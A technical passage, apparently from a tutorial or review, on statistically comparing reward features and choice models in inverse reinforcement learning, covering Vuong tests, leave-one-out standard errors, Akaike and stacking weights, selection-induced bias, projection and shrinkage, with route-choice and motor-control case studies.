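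Step 3 matters for reward features. According to *Testing non-nested structural equation models* (2014), one can skip it only when the models are known not to overlap, meaning that no parameter values make them identical. Two linear softmax models of the same choices always overlap, because both give every route equal probability when all the weights are zero. The models for sets A and C also coincide whenever only travel time matters. In that case every dᵢ is zero and the z statistic is not normally distributed, even in large samples.

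If the two models coincide at their best weights, nω̂² follows a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. The weights in this sum come from a matrix built from both models' scores and information matrices. In the simplest case, where the softmax rule is right and all the features are uncorrelated, each of the four unshared features gets a weight of one, and the sum is an ordinary chi-squared variable with four degrees of freedom. The observed 24.5 is well above its 5% threshold of 9.5.

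The check is most useful when one set is much longer than the other. Suppose only travel time matters, and one set adds 20 useless features to it while the other adds one. The longer set's log-likelihood would be higher by about 9.5, and z would average around 2, apparently favoring the longer set. But nω̂² would be about 21, the value expected by chance with 21 unshared features, so the check would usually stop the comparison.

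When the sets differ in size, the total in step 4 should also include a penalty. *Statistical Tests for Comparing Possibly Misspecified and Nonnested Models* (Golden, 2000) extends Vuong's method to most model selection criteria. With AIC, for example, half the AIC difference replaces the log-likelihood difference. The preliminary check in a two-stage procedure can also give the wrong result. *A nondegenerate Vuong test and post selection confidence intervals for semi/nonparametric models* (Liao and Shi, 2020) proposes a test that needs no such check and keeps the intended error rate in large samples, whether the models are nested, overlapping or entirely separate. This test is a sensible choice when nω̂² is close to its threshold.

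### The paired standard error for elpd

The same calculation works for WAIC and PSIS-LOO, with the standard error again equal to √n times the standard deviation of the per-choice differences. The leave-one-out terms already account for fitting, so the total needs no further penalty. If the differences are like those above, C leads by 4.0 with a standard error of 4.9. Taken at face value, this gives a probability of about 79% that C predicts better.

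Pairing matters because the same trips are hard to predict with either set. Suppose each set's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of either total is then 8.5, and treating the two totals as independent would give 12 for the standard error of their difference. The paired standard error is only 4.9 because the contributions have a correlation of 0.83. Checking whether two separate error bars overlap therefore makes the comparison look much less certain than it is.

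This standard error reflects the limited number of choices, so more posterior draws do not reduce it. The simulation error that Vehtari and Bockting study is separate. If it were as large as their limit of 1 unit for both models, with independent errors, it would raise the standard error only from 4.9 to 5.1. Dependence among each person's choices would raise the standard error further.

Non-nested comparisons can still give clear answers. *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* gives an example from a closely related choice model. Researchers asked residents in an area of Bangladesh whose wells contained arsenic whether they were interested in using a neighbor's well. One logistic regression used the arsenic level and the distance to the nearest safe well, and the other replaced the arsenic level with its logarithm. Both had the same number of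 parameters. The logarithmic version was better by 16.4 units with a standard error of 4.4, a difference of 3.7 standard errors.

Plotting the individual differences also showed that the lead came from the linear version's poor predictions for 10 to 15 households that had high arsenic levels and did not want to switch. A reward researcher deciding whether drivers respond to minutes or to the logarithm of minutes could make the same plot, and might find that a few very long trips determine which version predicts better.

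### When the standard error misleads

*Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) finds that the paired standard error is unreliable when the models make nearly the same predictions, the sample is small, or the models are badly misspecified.

The first problem is that the formula estimates only how much the leave-one-out difference would vary between datasets. The true difference in predictive fit also varies, because each dataset gives different fitted weights. When the models are similar, the two differences tend to move in opposite directions, so the error is larger than the variation in either one would suggest.

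Adding one useless feature shows how the paired standard-error formula can understate the error in a leave-one-out comparison. Let c be the feature's estimated weight divided by its standard error. In a large sample, adding the feature raises the log-likelihood by c²/2. Leave-one-out subtracts about 1 for fitting, which gives an estimated difference of c²/2 − 1 in favor of the larger set. On new data, the larger set is worse by c²/2 because the true weight is zero and the estimate is off by c standard errors. The error in the estimated difference is then c² − 1, which has a standard deviation of 1.4. The paired formula gives roughly |c|, which averages only 0.8.

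If c is 2, leave-one-out favors the larger set by 1 unit even though the smaller set is actually better by 2 units. If c is close to zero, leave-one-out favors the smaller set by 1 unit, and with 200 choices the standard error can be as low as 0.1. This looks like overwhelming evidence for the smaller set, even though the two fitted models make almost identical predictions.

Sivula and colleagues prove that in a nested regression where the extra feature has no effect, the error distribution stays skewed however much data there is. Non-nested comparisons are less affected. In their calculations where each model had one feature the other lacked, the worst skewness declined as the sample grew, most noticeably when the two features had equal effects. They suggest judging whether a feature matters by looking at the posterior for its weight in the larger model.

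They regard fewer than about 100 observations as a warning sign even when the models are well specified. In 2,000 simulated datasets at each of several sizes from 16 to 1,024, the standard error was usually too small when the sample or the effect was small. Small differences or slight misspecification require still more data. The Bayesian bootstrap, which reweights the individual differences at random instead of assuming a normal distribution, did no better in practice. However, the normal approximation fitted well with 128 observations and a moderate real effect across several kinds of model, including a Poisson regression and a spline.

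Outliers can bias the leave-one-out difference itself. When Sivula and colleagues shifted the mean of a single observation by 20 standard deviations, the difference could be too large, too small or of the wrong sign, depending on the case. A better standard error would not correct this bias. Sivula and colleagues recommend checking and improving the models before comparing them.

Set C's lead could have such a cause. Suppose the GPS logger recorded the wrong destination for one trip, and C happens to give the recorded route a probability of 0.20 while A gives it 0.004. That trip alone would contribute 3.9 of the 4.0 units, which is compatible with an overall standard deviation of 0.35. Sorting the 200 differences and checking the largest few would reveal this in a minute.

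### Fitting both sets together

Instead of choosing between A and C, the researcher can fit their union: travel time, distance, turns, gradient and signals. Both candidates are nested in it, so the ordinary tests apply again. The larger Set B contains all five features and reached −203.5, so the union cannot fit better than that. Suppose it reaches −203.8:

| | Set A | Set C | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
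| Features | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Log-likelihood | −210.0 | −206.0 | −203.8 |
| AIC | 426.0 | 418.0 | 417.6 |
| BIC | 435.9 | 427.9 | 434.1 |

Adding gradient and signals to Set A raises the log-likelihood by 6.2 (p = 0.002 with two degrees of freedom). Adding distance and turns to Set C raises it by 2.2 (p = 0.11). These results are good evidence that gradient and signals improve on Set A's features, but little evidence either way about distance and turns.

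This doesn't contradict Vuong's z of 0.8. The nested tests check whether each set is missing something, while Vuong's test compares how close each set is to the truth on its own. One result can be significant and the other not, even though the gap between them is well within the noise. The nested tests also assume that the union is correctly specified. If it isn't, a weighted sum replaces the chi-squared distribution, as in step 3. *Selecting the Best Linear Regression Model* finds a similar dependence for linear regression, where Vuong's approach becomes simpler if a larger, correctly specified model contains both candidates.

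The union of the two feature sets is often the best model to report. Kelter (2020), in *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting*, describes a view of model comparison in which the researcher treats one encompassing model as the best available description of future data, without believing it to be true. A union with sensible priors can serve as that model. The main objection is that its individual weights are unreliable if the rival features are near-duplicates. Some rivals also have no natural union. For example, if two models use the same features but different rules for turning them into choices, combining their feature lists changes nothing.

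### What Akaike weights mean

Some researchers prefer to spread their support over the candidates. Akaike weights do this by exponentiating the scores:

wₘ = exp(−Δₘ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

where Δₘ is model m's AIC minus the lowest AIC among the candidates. With only A and C in the comparison, a difference of 8 gives C a weight of 0.98 and A a weight of 0.02. It is tempting to conclude that C is 98% likely to predict better, but the paired standard error put that probability at about 79%.

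The gap arises because 0.98 makes sense as a probability only if one of the two sets is true. If C were true, its average lead per choice would be about half the variance of the differences, or 0.06, which comes to 12 units over 200 choices. If A were true, C would trail by about 12. The observed lead of 4 is 1.7 standard errors below the value expected if C were true and 3.3 above the value expected if A were true. It fits neither well, but it is about 55 times as probable under C as under A, which matches the ratio of the Akaike weights.

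If neither set is true, the weights can be far too extreme. Suppose A and C are equally far from the truth. With a standard error of 4.9, one of them would still get a weight of 0.98 or more in about 42% of datasets. With 20,000 choices, this would happen in about 94% of datasets, because the noise in the total grows with the number of choices and the weight formula doesn't account for it.

Comparing candidates of different sizes raises a further difficulty. Kelter notes that AIC and BIC can be derived from the same Bayesian framework with different prior probabilities for the models. BIC corresponds to equal priors. Turning BIC's weights into Akaike weights requires multiplying each model's prior by (√n/e)ᵏ, which is 5.2 per feature at n = 200. This would give Set B a prior advantage over Set A of 141 to 1, rising to 141,000 to 1 at n = 20,000. Few researchers believe that a longer feature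 list is that much more probable in advance, or would want this belief to depend on how many choices they record.

Akaike weights are still useful as a compact way of reporting AIC differences, provided that the reader also gets the standard errors.

### Stacking

Stacking, which Vehtari and colleagues prefer to exponentiated scores, chooses the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that maximize

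Σᵢ log Σₘ wₘ pₘ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

where pₘ(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ) is model m's leave-one-out probability for choice i. For A and C, if the differences are small and roughly normal, the best weight on C is about one half plus the mean difference divided by the variance. That is 0.5 + 0.02/0.12, or about two thirds. So the same data give C an Akaike weight of 0.98 and a stacking weight of 0.66. Stacking keeps a third of the weight on A because A predicts many trips better, and a mixture loses less on the trips that either set gets wrong.

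In this example the mixture scores only about 1.4 units better than C alone, and that figure isn't corrected for fitting the weight to the same data. The gain would be larger if the sets failed on very different trips. Sivula and colleagues recommend averaging when no model is clearly the best. They cite Yao and colleagues (2018), who found that weighting models by their leave-one-out scores gave better predictions when the weights accounted for the uncertainty in those scores, and that stacking gave better predictions still.

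Akaike weights and stacking also treat duplicates differently. Suppose Sets A and C have equal AIC, and someone adds a third candidate that is Set A with distance in miles instead of kilometers. Each candidate now gets an Akaike weight of one third, so the total weight on A's features rises from one half to two thirds without any new evidence. With stacking, the two versions of A together get the same weight that A would have received alone.

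Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model's predictions by its posterior probability, also assumes that one candidate is true, which Kelter calls often strongly unrealistic. Stacking doesn't need this assumption, but its weights are not probabilities that the models are true, and Sivula and colleagues warn that interpreting them is not straightforward. A stacked prediction also mixes two sets of choice probabilities, so it gives no single list of reward weights. This is fine for a navigation company that only needs to predict routes, but a model with the union of the two feature sets is more informative for someone who wants to know what drivers value.

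### Utility against regret on a real road network

*Comparing Regret Minimization and Utility Maximization for Route Choice* (Mai, Frejinger and Bastin, 2015) compares non-nested models on 1,832 recorded trips in Borlänge, Sweden, with more than 37,000 link choices on a road network of 3,077 nodes and 7,459 links. The paper compares choice models more than reward features, because nearly all the models use the same few features: travel time, left turns, U-turns and a constant.

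The utility models are versions of the recursive logit with linear rewards. In the regret models, the cost of a link also depends on the alternatives at the same junction. The original regret formula adds up, over the alternatives and the features,

log(1 + exp(β(x′ − x)))

where x is the feature value of the chosen link and x′ that of an alternative. With β = −1 per minute, choosing a link that is five minutes slower than an alternative adds 5.0 to the regret, while choosing one that is five minutes faster adds only 0.007. Being outperformed therefore hurts much more than outperforming helps.

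Mai and colleagues tested three regret models. The generalized version replaces the 1 in the formula with a fitted number λ between 0 and 1 for each feature. The extended version adds terms for how strongly the alternatives count, and the averaged version divides the extended regret by the number of outgoing links. They split the trips at random 40 times, fitting each model to 80% and scoring it on the other 20% by the average negative log-likelihood per trip. The table adds AIC, calculated from their log-likelihoods:

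| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | Held-out loss per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 4 | −6303.9 | 12,616 | 3.39 |
| Utility, with link size | 5 | −6045.6 | 12,101 | 3.25 |
| Utility, noise varying by link | 7 | −6187.9 | 12,390 | 3.36 |
| Utility, varying noise and link size | 8 | −5952.0 | 11,920 | 3.20 |
| Generalized regret | 8 | −7931.6 | 15,879 | 4.46 |
| Averaged regret | 12 | −5661.6 | 11,347 | 3.31 |
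| Extended regret | 12 | −5500.4 | 11,025 | 3.00 |

Link size is a feature that corrects for the similarity of overlapping routes. Extended regret did best on both measures, and the best utility model came second on held-out trips. Mai and colleagues note that a likelihood-ratio test cannot compare most of the regret models with the utility models, because these models are not nested. They did not use Vuong's test or report standard errors for the differences in held-out loss. Averaging over 40 splits makes the result depend less on how the trips were divided, but every split uses the same 1,832 trips.

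A rough calculation suggests that extended regret's lead of 0.20 per trip over the best utility model is not noise. The lead would be within two standard errors only if the per-trip differences between the two models had a standard deviation above 4.3, which is more than the average loss. But a standard deviation of just 0.65 would put the 0.03 gap between the plain utility model and the one with varying noise within two standard errors. Dependence between trips would make both gaps less certain. The 1,832 trips have only 1,420 distinct pairs of origin and destination, so random splits often put trips between the same two places on both sides of the split.

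The averaged regret model shows why held-out scores are worth computing. It has the second-best AIC, 573 below that of the best utility model, but ranks only fourth on held-out trips. Its loss per trip was 3.09 on the full data and 3.31 on held-out trips, a gap of about 400 units over the whole dataset, whereas the AIC penalty corrects for a gap of only 12. Unstable estimation may explain the difference. Several of the model's parameters stopped at or near their bounds, its U-turn weight of −7.3 had a standard error of 65, and the regret models took 300 to 500 iterations to fit, compared with about 30 for the utility models. Unlucky splits do not explain it, because the four utility models did slightly better on the held-out trips than on the full data.

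Mai and colleagues say that the result favors the regret framework, but a regret model also came last by a wide margin. The winner has more parameters than any of the utility models, and its fitted λ was almost zero for left turns and U-turns, which makes the regret linear in those two features. Its success is better evidence that the alternatives at a junction affect drivers' choices than that drivers minimize regret. Mai and colleagues suggest trying nonlinear utilities. A utility model with features for the alternatives at each junction would make a fairer comparison. Vuong's test could then compare the two models using each trip's log-likelihood under both, without refitting either.

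## Searching through many feature subsets

Sets A, B and C are three of the 64 subsets of six route features. With p candidate features there are 2^p subsets, so the 22 taxi features of Ziebart and colleagues give about four million. A researcher who searches through many subsets usually reports the best score. Even if each score is unbiased, the best one is too high on average, because the top-scoring set tends to be one whose random error raised its score. Statisticians call this selection-induced bias.

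### How large the bias gets

In *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, Piironen and Vehtari (2015) write each score as u + e, where u is the model's true predictive fit and e is the error in the estimate. If several feature sets predict equally well, the search selects the one with the largest e.

For Sets A and C, the difference in elpd had a standard error of 4.9. Errors that both sets share cancel in this difference, which leaves an error in each score with a standard deviation of 4.9/√2, or 3.5. If K equally good sets have independent normal errors of this size, the winner's score is too high by 3.5 times the expected maximum of K standard normal numbers. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, approximate that maximum by Φ⁻¹((K − 0.5)/K), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative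 distribution:

| Equally good sets (K) | Expected maximum | Approximation | Bias in the route example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.64 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.29 | 11.3 |

With ten such sets, the bias is larger than Set C's 4.0-unit lead over Set A. Real subsets overlap, which makes their errors more alike and the bias smaller. de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, prove that real differences in quality can only reduce the amount by which the best score exceeds the best model's true score. For equally good models, the bias grows in proportion to √n, so 100 times as many choices would make it ten times larger, while a real advantage would become 100 times larger.

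The shared errors greatly affect how much the winner's score is inflated. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) chose the best of eight language-model setups with a budget of 64 test questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's measured accuracy exceeded the best true accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. When each answered its own eight questions, the excess was 18.9 points.

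A complexity penalty does not remove the bias. If a researcher tests 20 useless, uncorrelated features one at a time on the 200 route choices, the chance that at least one lowers the criterion is about 97% for AIC and 35% for BIC. The best of the 20 typically has an estimated weight 2.1 standard errors from zero. Leave-one-out estimates that adding this feature improves predictions by 1.2 units, but adding it makes them worse by 2.2.

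### Searches that did worse than no features

Because trying every subset is rarely feasible, researchers often use forward search, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most. A study with data from Stockholm did this with BIC. Piironen and Vehtari tested forward search on simulated regressions with 100 candidate variables, 15 of which mattered. They generated 50 datasets for each setting, with 100, 200 or 400 observations per dataset.

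With 100 observations, searches guided by ten-fold cross-validation or WAIC often chose models that predicted about as badly as a model with no variables, or worse. The cross-validation score was accurate on average for the model with no variables and the model with all 100, since neither involved selection. For the selected models in between, the score was far too high, and it was still visibly too high with 400 observations. On average, no selected model predicted better than Bayesian averaging over the subsets. Five real datasets gave similar results, with considerable bias in the three smallest.

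McLatchie and Vehtari compared models with one predictor each on 100 observations. With two candidates, the bias was negligible. With 100 candidates, choosing by the leave-one-out score was unsafe unless the one real predictor had a standardized coefficient above about 0.3.

Their correction uses only the scores the search has already produced. At each step of a forward search, it estimates the spread of the candidates' gains from the upper half of them, then multiplies the spread by the expected maximum. If the best gain is smaller than this product, the method subtracts 1.5 times the product from that gain. The factor exceeds 1 because an unusually good leave-one-out score tends to go with unusually poor predictions of new data. The search stops at the size with the highest corrected total.

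For the 20 useless route features, the spread is about 1.06 and the approximate maximum is 1.96, so their product is 2.1. The best gain, 1.2, is smaller than this, so the correction applies and turns it into a loss of 1.9, close to the true loss of 2.2. The factor of 1.5 is less secure than this agreement suggests, because it is based on a correlation from a single experiment by Watanabe. In McLatchie and Vehtari's simulations, the correction was too small when there were as many variables as observations. McLatchie and Vehtari also provide a check that fits a Pareto tail to the candidates' gains, and they advise against the correction if k-hat is too high.

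When there are only two models, they consider a difference of more than 4 units safe to act on, but how safe it is depends on the standard error. In their illustration, the standard error is 2, so a difference of 4 makes the better-scoring model about 98% likely to be better. Set C's lead is also 4.0, but its standard error is 4.9, which lowers that probability to 79%.

### Projection from a reference model

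Projection prediction separates predicting well from finding a short list of features. For the route data it would work as follows:

1. Fit one reference model with all the candidate features and a sensible prior, and check that it predicts well.
2. For each posterior draw and each subset under consideration, find the subset's weights that best reproduce the reference model's choice probabilities.
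3. Starting with no features, repeatedly add the feature that brings the subset's probabilities closest to those of the reference model.
4. Choose the smallest subset whose predictions of held-out choices are nearly as good as the reference model's.

Closeness in the second and third steps means a low Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over choices and draws. For one choice, this is

Σⱼ p*ⱼ log(p*ⱼ / pⱼ)

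where p*ⱼ is the reference model's probability for route j and pⱼ is the subset's. Minimizing it is the same as fitting the subset by maximum likelihood with p* in place of the observed choice. If the reference model gives four routes probabilities of 0.40, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.09 and the person took the second, an ordinary fit uses only the fact that the second route was taken. Projection uses all four probabilities. With a linear softmax reward, the projected weights make the subset's expected feature totals equal the reference model's, which is the matching condition of maximum-entropy IRL with the reference model standing in for the demonstrations.

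Replacing the observed choices with a reference model's predicted probabilities removes much of the noise that a search would otherwise fit. *Projective Inference in High-dimensional Problems* (Piironen, Paasiniemi and Vehtari, 2018) illustrates this with 30 observations and 500 features, 150 of them relevant. The relevant features stood out much more clearly when ranked by their correlation with a reference model's predictions than with the noisy outcome. In Piironen and Vehtari's comparison, projection was the most reliable way to simplify the full model, and its results varied least between datasets.

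Choosing the number of features still requires held-out data. An older rule keeps enough features to remove 95% of the empty model's divergence from the reference model, but it chose too few variables for two of the real datasets and too many for two others. Piironen and Vehtari suggest choosing the smallest subset that, with at least 95% probability, loses no more than 5% of the reference model's advantage over the empty model. Choosing the size adds little bias because it involves few comparisons. With 20 features, it compares only 21 subsets, while the forward search before it considers 210.

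Projection finds a minimal list of features for prediction, which may omit features that people care about. If travel time and distance are near-duplicates, it may keep only one, which is not evidence that drivers ignore the other. A poor reference model also passes its errors on to every subset. Because projection tries so many lists of weights, it is much easier to apply to listed routes than to a planning model.

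### Shrinkage priors

If using all the features costs nothing, there may be no need to select any. A shrinkage prior keeps every feature but pulls weak weights toward zero. Piironen and colleagues describe the horseshoe:

θⱼ ~ Normal(0, τ²λⱼ²), with λⱼ ~ half-Cauchy(0, 1)

The global scale τ pulls all the weights toward zero, while the long tail of the half-Cauchy distribution lets a few λⱼ be large enough for their weights to escape. If about p₀ of the p features should matter, they recommend a prior for τ with scale

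τ₀ = p₀ / (p − p₀) × σ/√n

where σ is the noise level in a linear regression. A softmax model has no σ, but if the features are standardized within each list and the routes are about equally likely, each choice carries roughly as much information as an observation with σ = 1. With 20 features, of which perhaps four matter, and 200 choices, τ₀ is 0.018. At that τ, a weight with λ = 1 shrinks to about 6% of its unpenalized estimate, while one with λ = 20 keeps 96%.

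The regularized horseshoe replaces λⱼ² with c²λⱼ² / (c² + τ²λⱼ²), so that even the largest weights have a prior scale of at most c. This helps when the likelihood has no maximum, for example when nobody takes the toll routes.

Shrinkage makes the candidates' predictions more alike, which reduces selection-induced bias. On four real datasets, McLatchie and Vehtari found that it also led to smaller and more stable selections. But a shrinkage prior leaves every weight nonzero, so it does not produce a feature list. Dropping each feature whose posterior interval includes zero can remove both of two near-duplicates, because both intervals may include zero even when the data clearly rule out both weights being zero together. A researcher who needs a short list can use the shrunken model as the reference for projection.

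Some IRL methods already use shrinkage, though not always on the weights themselves. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) adds absolute-value and squared penalties to the change in the weights at each iteration. These penalties favor changing only a few weights at a time, but the final reward can still use every feature.

### Repeating the search inside each fold

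Nested validation measures how well the whole search works. For the route data, the researcher would:

1. Divide the 20 people into ten groups of two.
2. Set one group aside and run the entire search on the other 18 people, including any inner cross-validation, choice of transformations and choice of size.
3. Score the selected feature set on the two people left out.
4. Repeat for every group and add up the scores.
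5. Run the search once more on all 20 people to obtain the feature set to report.

As before, each person's trips stay together, so the score measures performance on new people. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on updating clinical models, notes that nested validation estimates the performance of the selection procedure, not of the final model. Different groups may lead to different feature sets, which is useful to report. If gradient appears in all ten sets and signals in only four, the data support gradient much more consistently.

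The main drawback of nested validation is computation. A forward search over 20 features with PSIS-LOO fits 210 models, so repeating it for ten groups requires 2,100 more. Using ten-fold cross-validation instead of PSIS-LOO inside each search raises that to 21,000. Nested validation also doesn't improve the search. As Gelman and colleagues point out, it can remove the bias from the reported score while the search still chooses a poor model.

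### Structural risk minimization

Some IRL selection methods also avoid using likelihood. *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2023) measures a candidate reward's error with the policy gradient, the rate at which expected total reward changes with changes in the demonstrator's policy. If the policy is optimal for a reward, this gradient is zero. The method estimates the gradient from each demonstration and uses its average size as the error.

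To this error they add a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random plus and minus signs. For a linear reward, the complexity at step k is at most

(B/√M) Σₚ Φₚ(k)

where M is the number of trajectories, B limits the size of the weights, and Φₚ(k) is the largest size of feature p at that step. The full penalty is

2L Σₜ Σₖ≥ₜ γ^(k−t) Gₜ (B/√M) Σₚ Φₚ(k)

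where Gₜ is the largest gradient of the log policy at step t and L limits how fast the error measure can change. (The paper's final formula has 1/(2L) where its earlier steps imply 2L. For the error measure in its tests, that would make the penalty four times too small.)

Unlike AIC's penalty, this one depends on the features' units. Recording distance in meters instead of kilometers multiplies that feature's contribution to the penalty by 1,000. A redundant feature also adds to the penalty, even if the data cannot determine its weight.

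Qu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a linear system with quadratic costs. They used five nested classes of polynomial features and 1,000 trajectories. Averaged over 50 trials, the combined score was best for the third class, the smallest that contained the true reward. In a few trials, the method selected a class that was too small. Human demonstrations would be a harder test, since the true reward would probably not be in any class.

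The policy gradient measures whether small changes in behavior could earn more reward, which a likelihood score does not measure directly. Computing it requires a model of the policy but does not require solving a planning problem for each reward. However, the gradient can also be zero at the worst possible policy. If every trip ends at the goal, every policy earns the same total progress, so the true gradient for a reward based only on progress is always zero. A likelihood score would show that this reward predicts routes no better than guessing.

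### Selecting polynomial features by correlation

Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automatically generate candidate features consisting of every state variable, its square and all the pairwise products. Matching the expected values of these features also matches the means and covariances of the states. The method then estimates the density of each state in the demonstrations and multiplies these densities along each trajectory to approximate the trajectory's probability. It ranks the features by an F-statistic, which measures how strongly each feature's total over a trajectory is related to the log of that probability. Maximum-entropy IRL then fits weights for the highest-ranked features.

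This ranking is fast because it tests each feature separately, but for the same reason it can select several near-duplicates. It also relies on common trajectories having high reward. In taxi data, a road might appear often just because many trips start nearby.

Baimukashev and colleagues judged the features by training a new policy on each learned reward and measuring how much of the true reward it earned in three simulated control tasks:

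| Task | Selected features | All candidates | Hand-picked features | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −217 | −221 | −214 | −157 |
| CartPole | 455 | 115 | 93 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −135 | −132 | −500 | −74 |

Feature selection made a large difference only in CartPole, since using all the candidates earned about as much in the other two tasks. A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), added third-order features and tested the method on four simulated robots. Its rewards had 10 to 20 weights, compared with 609 in the neural rewards of two adversarial methods, and the resulting policies earned more in all four tasks.

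A reward may predict recorded actions well but lead to poor behavior when an algorithm optimizes it and reaches states that the demonstrator never visited. Earned reward can reveal this failure when likelihood misses it, but measuring it requires the true reward, which researchers have in a simulator and almost never have for people. Both papers also compare the states that the demonstrator and the new policy visit, which requires only demonstrations and a simulator.

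Likelihood also reflects how consistently people choose. Doubling every weight changes neither the optimal policy nor the reward it earns. But in a softmax model, it raises the probability of choosing a route that is better by one unit from 0.73 to 0.88, and recorded choices can show which probability fits better. For human demonstrations, researchers can reasonably use the correlation ranking to shorten a long candidate list before comparing held-out likelihoods, as long as they repeat the ranking inside every fold.

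## Where the scores disagree on real behavior

None of the studies below reports all four scores for the same behavior, so most of the disagreements are between one score and another measure of fit, such as the share of choices predicted correctly. The studies of Stockholm drivers and of mice in a maze compare rewards directly. The studies of people tracking a target and of people trading money against another person's pain do so in part. The other two compare learning rules, but similar problems arise with reward features.

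### Route choices in Stockholm

Danielsson, Gundlegård and Rydergren fitted logit models to GPS trips between 124 busy pairs of zones in *Analysis of Key Route Attributes for Route Choice Model Estimation*. They used 65,784 trips from a two-week period for fitting and 83,800 from the next two weeks for testing. The options for each trip were the routes drivers had used between the same two zones in the fitting period, 1,303 routes in all. A forward search guided by BIC chose eight of nine candidate attributes, including travel time, length and the share of the route on major roads. A rival model used attributes from an earlier study, probably six of them, judging by the gap between its BIC and minus twice its log-likelihood.

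| | Rival | Eight attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −120,434 | −119,713 |
| BIC | 240,932 | 239,512 |
| Test trips predicted correctly | 69.2% | 72.6% |
| Error in predicted route shares, test trips | 0.169 | 0.172 |

With this many trips, BIC's penalty is about 11 per attribute, or about 22 for the two extra attributes. Adding them lowers minus twice the log-likelihood by 1,442, which is 65 times the penalty, so BIC favors including them. AIC would too, with a penalty of 4.

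These numbers make the result look more certain than it is, because the trips are not independent. Each pair of zones has about 530 training trips, and anything the attributes miss about a route, such as an awkward merge, affects every trip on it. If the data held only as much information as 570 independent trips, the gap in log-likelihood would shrink by a factor of 115, and BIC would slightly favor the rival. For 1,303 routes, 570 is a pessimistic figure but not an absurd one. The test trips can't resolve this uncertainty because they run between the same zones. Holding out whole pairs of zones would show whether the extra attributes help predict choices among new routes.

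The gain in correct predictions has the same weakness. It is about 2,840 test trips, and the average pair has 676, so the whole gain could come from a different top-ranked route for five or six pairs.

The rival predicted route shares better on the training trips too (0.188 against 0.191), so overfitting doesn't explain its advantage. Likelihood and share error penalize different mistakes. Suppose drivers split 98 to 2 between two routes, and a model gives the rare route a probability of 0.1%. Its share error is 0.019, and it loses 0.041 units of log-likelihood per trip. If drivers split evenly and the model predicts 60 to 40, the share error rises to 0.1, but the loss falls to 0.020. Someone who needs to forecast traffic on each road might reasonably care more about share error. Still, a difference of 0.003 with no standard error is weak evidence for the rival.

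A larger problem is that both models' softmax probabilities must be badly off, perhaps because one set of weights cannot suit every pair of zones. The eight-attribute model ranked the chosen route first for 75.5% of the training trips, yet its average log-likelihood per trip is −1.82, which is equivalent to giving the chosen route a probability of 16%. A crude rule could give the model's top-ranked route a probability of 75.5% and split the rest evenly among the other routes. If wrong predictions are no more common where there are many routes, this rule has a log-likelihood of about −75,000. That is some 45,000 units better than the fitted model, while the two candidates differ by 721. AIC and BIC only rank the candidates, so they would not reveal this problem, but a plot of predicted against observed shares would.

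Danielsson and colleagues also found that correct predictions rose from 72.6% to 83.2% when they dropped routes that only one driver had used. The two figures are not comparable, because the second task has fewer options and is easier.

### Trajectory error in lane changes

Trajectory error, the distance between predicted and recorded positions, can favor a feature that makes a lane-change model worse if it is the only measure used. It is the obvious measure for an added feature because the model predicts positions on the road instead of a choice among listed routes.

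Suppose half of all drivers behind a slow truck move into the next lane, 3.5 meters to the side, and the other half stay in their lane. A model that predicts the average path, straight along the lane marking, is off by 1.75 meters for every driver. Another model correctly treats the two lanes as equally likely. If the researcher scores it on a path drawn at random from its predictions, it is exactly right half the time and 3.5 meters off otherwise, for a root-mean-square error of about 2.5 meters. The first model therefore has the lower trajectory error, even though no driver takes the path it predicts.

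Likelihood ranks the two models in the opposite order. If both use a standard deviation of 0.3 meters for drivers' distance from a predicted path, the two-lane model gives each recorded position a log-likelihood about 16 units higher. A feature that pulled predictions toward the lane marking would reduce the trajectory error but greatly lower the likelihood. Researchers who report trajectory error should also report the log probability of held-out trajectories with and without the new feature.

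### Tracking a moving target

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, compared four models of how people follow a randomly moving target with a mouse cursor or a finger. Each model contains the previous one as a special case:

| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Uncertainty about the target's position |
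| Optimal actor | Variable movements and uncertainty about the cursor's position |
| Bounded actor | A cost for large movements |
| Subjective actor | Possibly mistaken beliefs about how the target moves |

Only the bounded actor adds a reward feature, the effort of moving. The subjective actor changes the dynamics that the person expects, not the reward.

Straub and Rothkopf compared the models by WAIC, with each trial as one observation. In the mouse data, the subjective actor had the best score for all three participants. In the finger data, it was best for two of three, and the bounded actor was best for the third.

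That exception may be a participant who had accurate beliefs about the target. In that case, the subjective actor's two extra parameters would only fit noise, and its WAIC would on average be slightly worse than the bounded actor's. Because the subjective actor can reproduce the bounded actor's predictions exactly, a deficit of much more than two units would suggest a problem with the prior, the sampler or the noise model.

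The finger experiment had five conditions, which differed in how erratically the target moved. Straub and Rothkopf also fitted each model to four conditions and predicted behavior in the fifth. The subjective actor had the highest log-likelihood, and its estimates of perceptual uncertainty were the most consistent. This is compatible with the exception, because WAIC over trials estimates how well a model predicts new trials in conditions it was fitted to, while this test measures prediction in a new condition. The test was small, with only three participants and five conditions.

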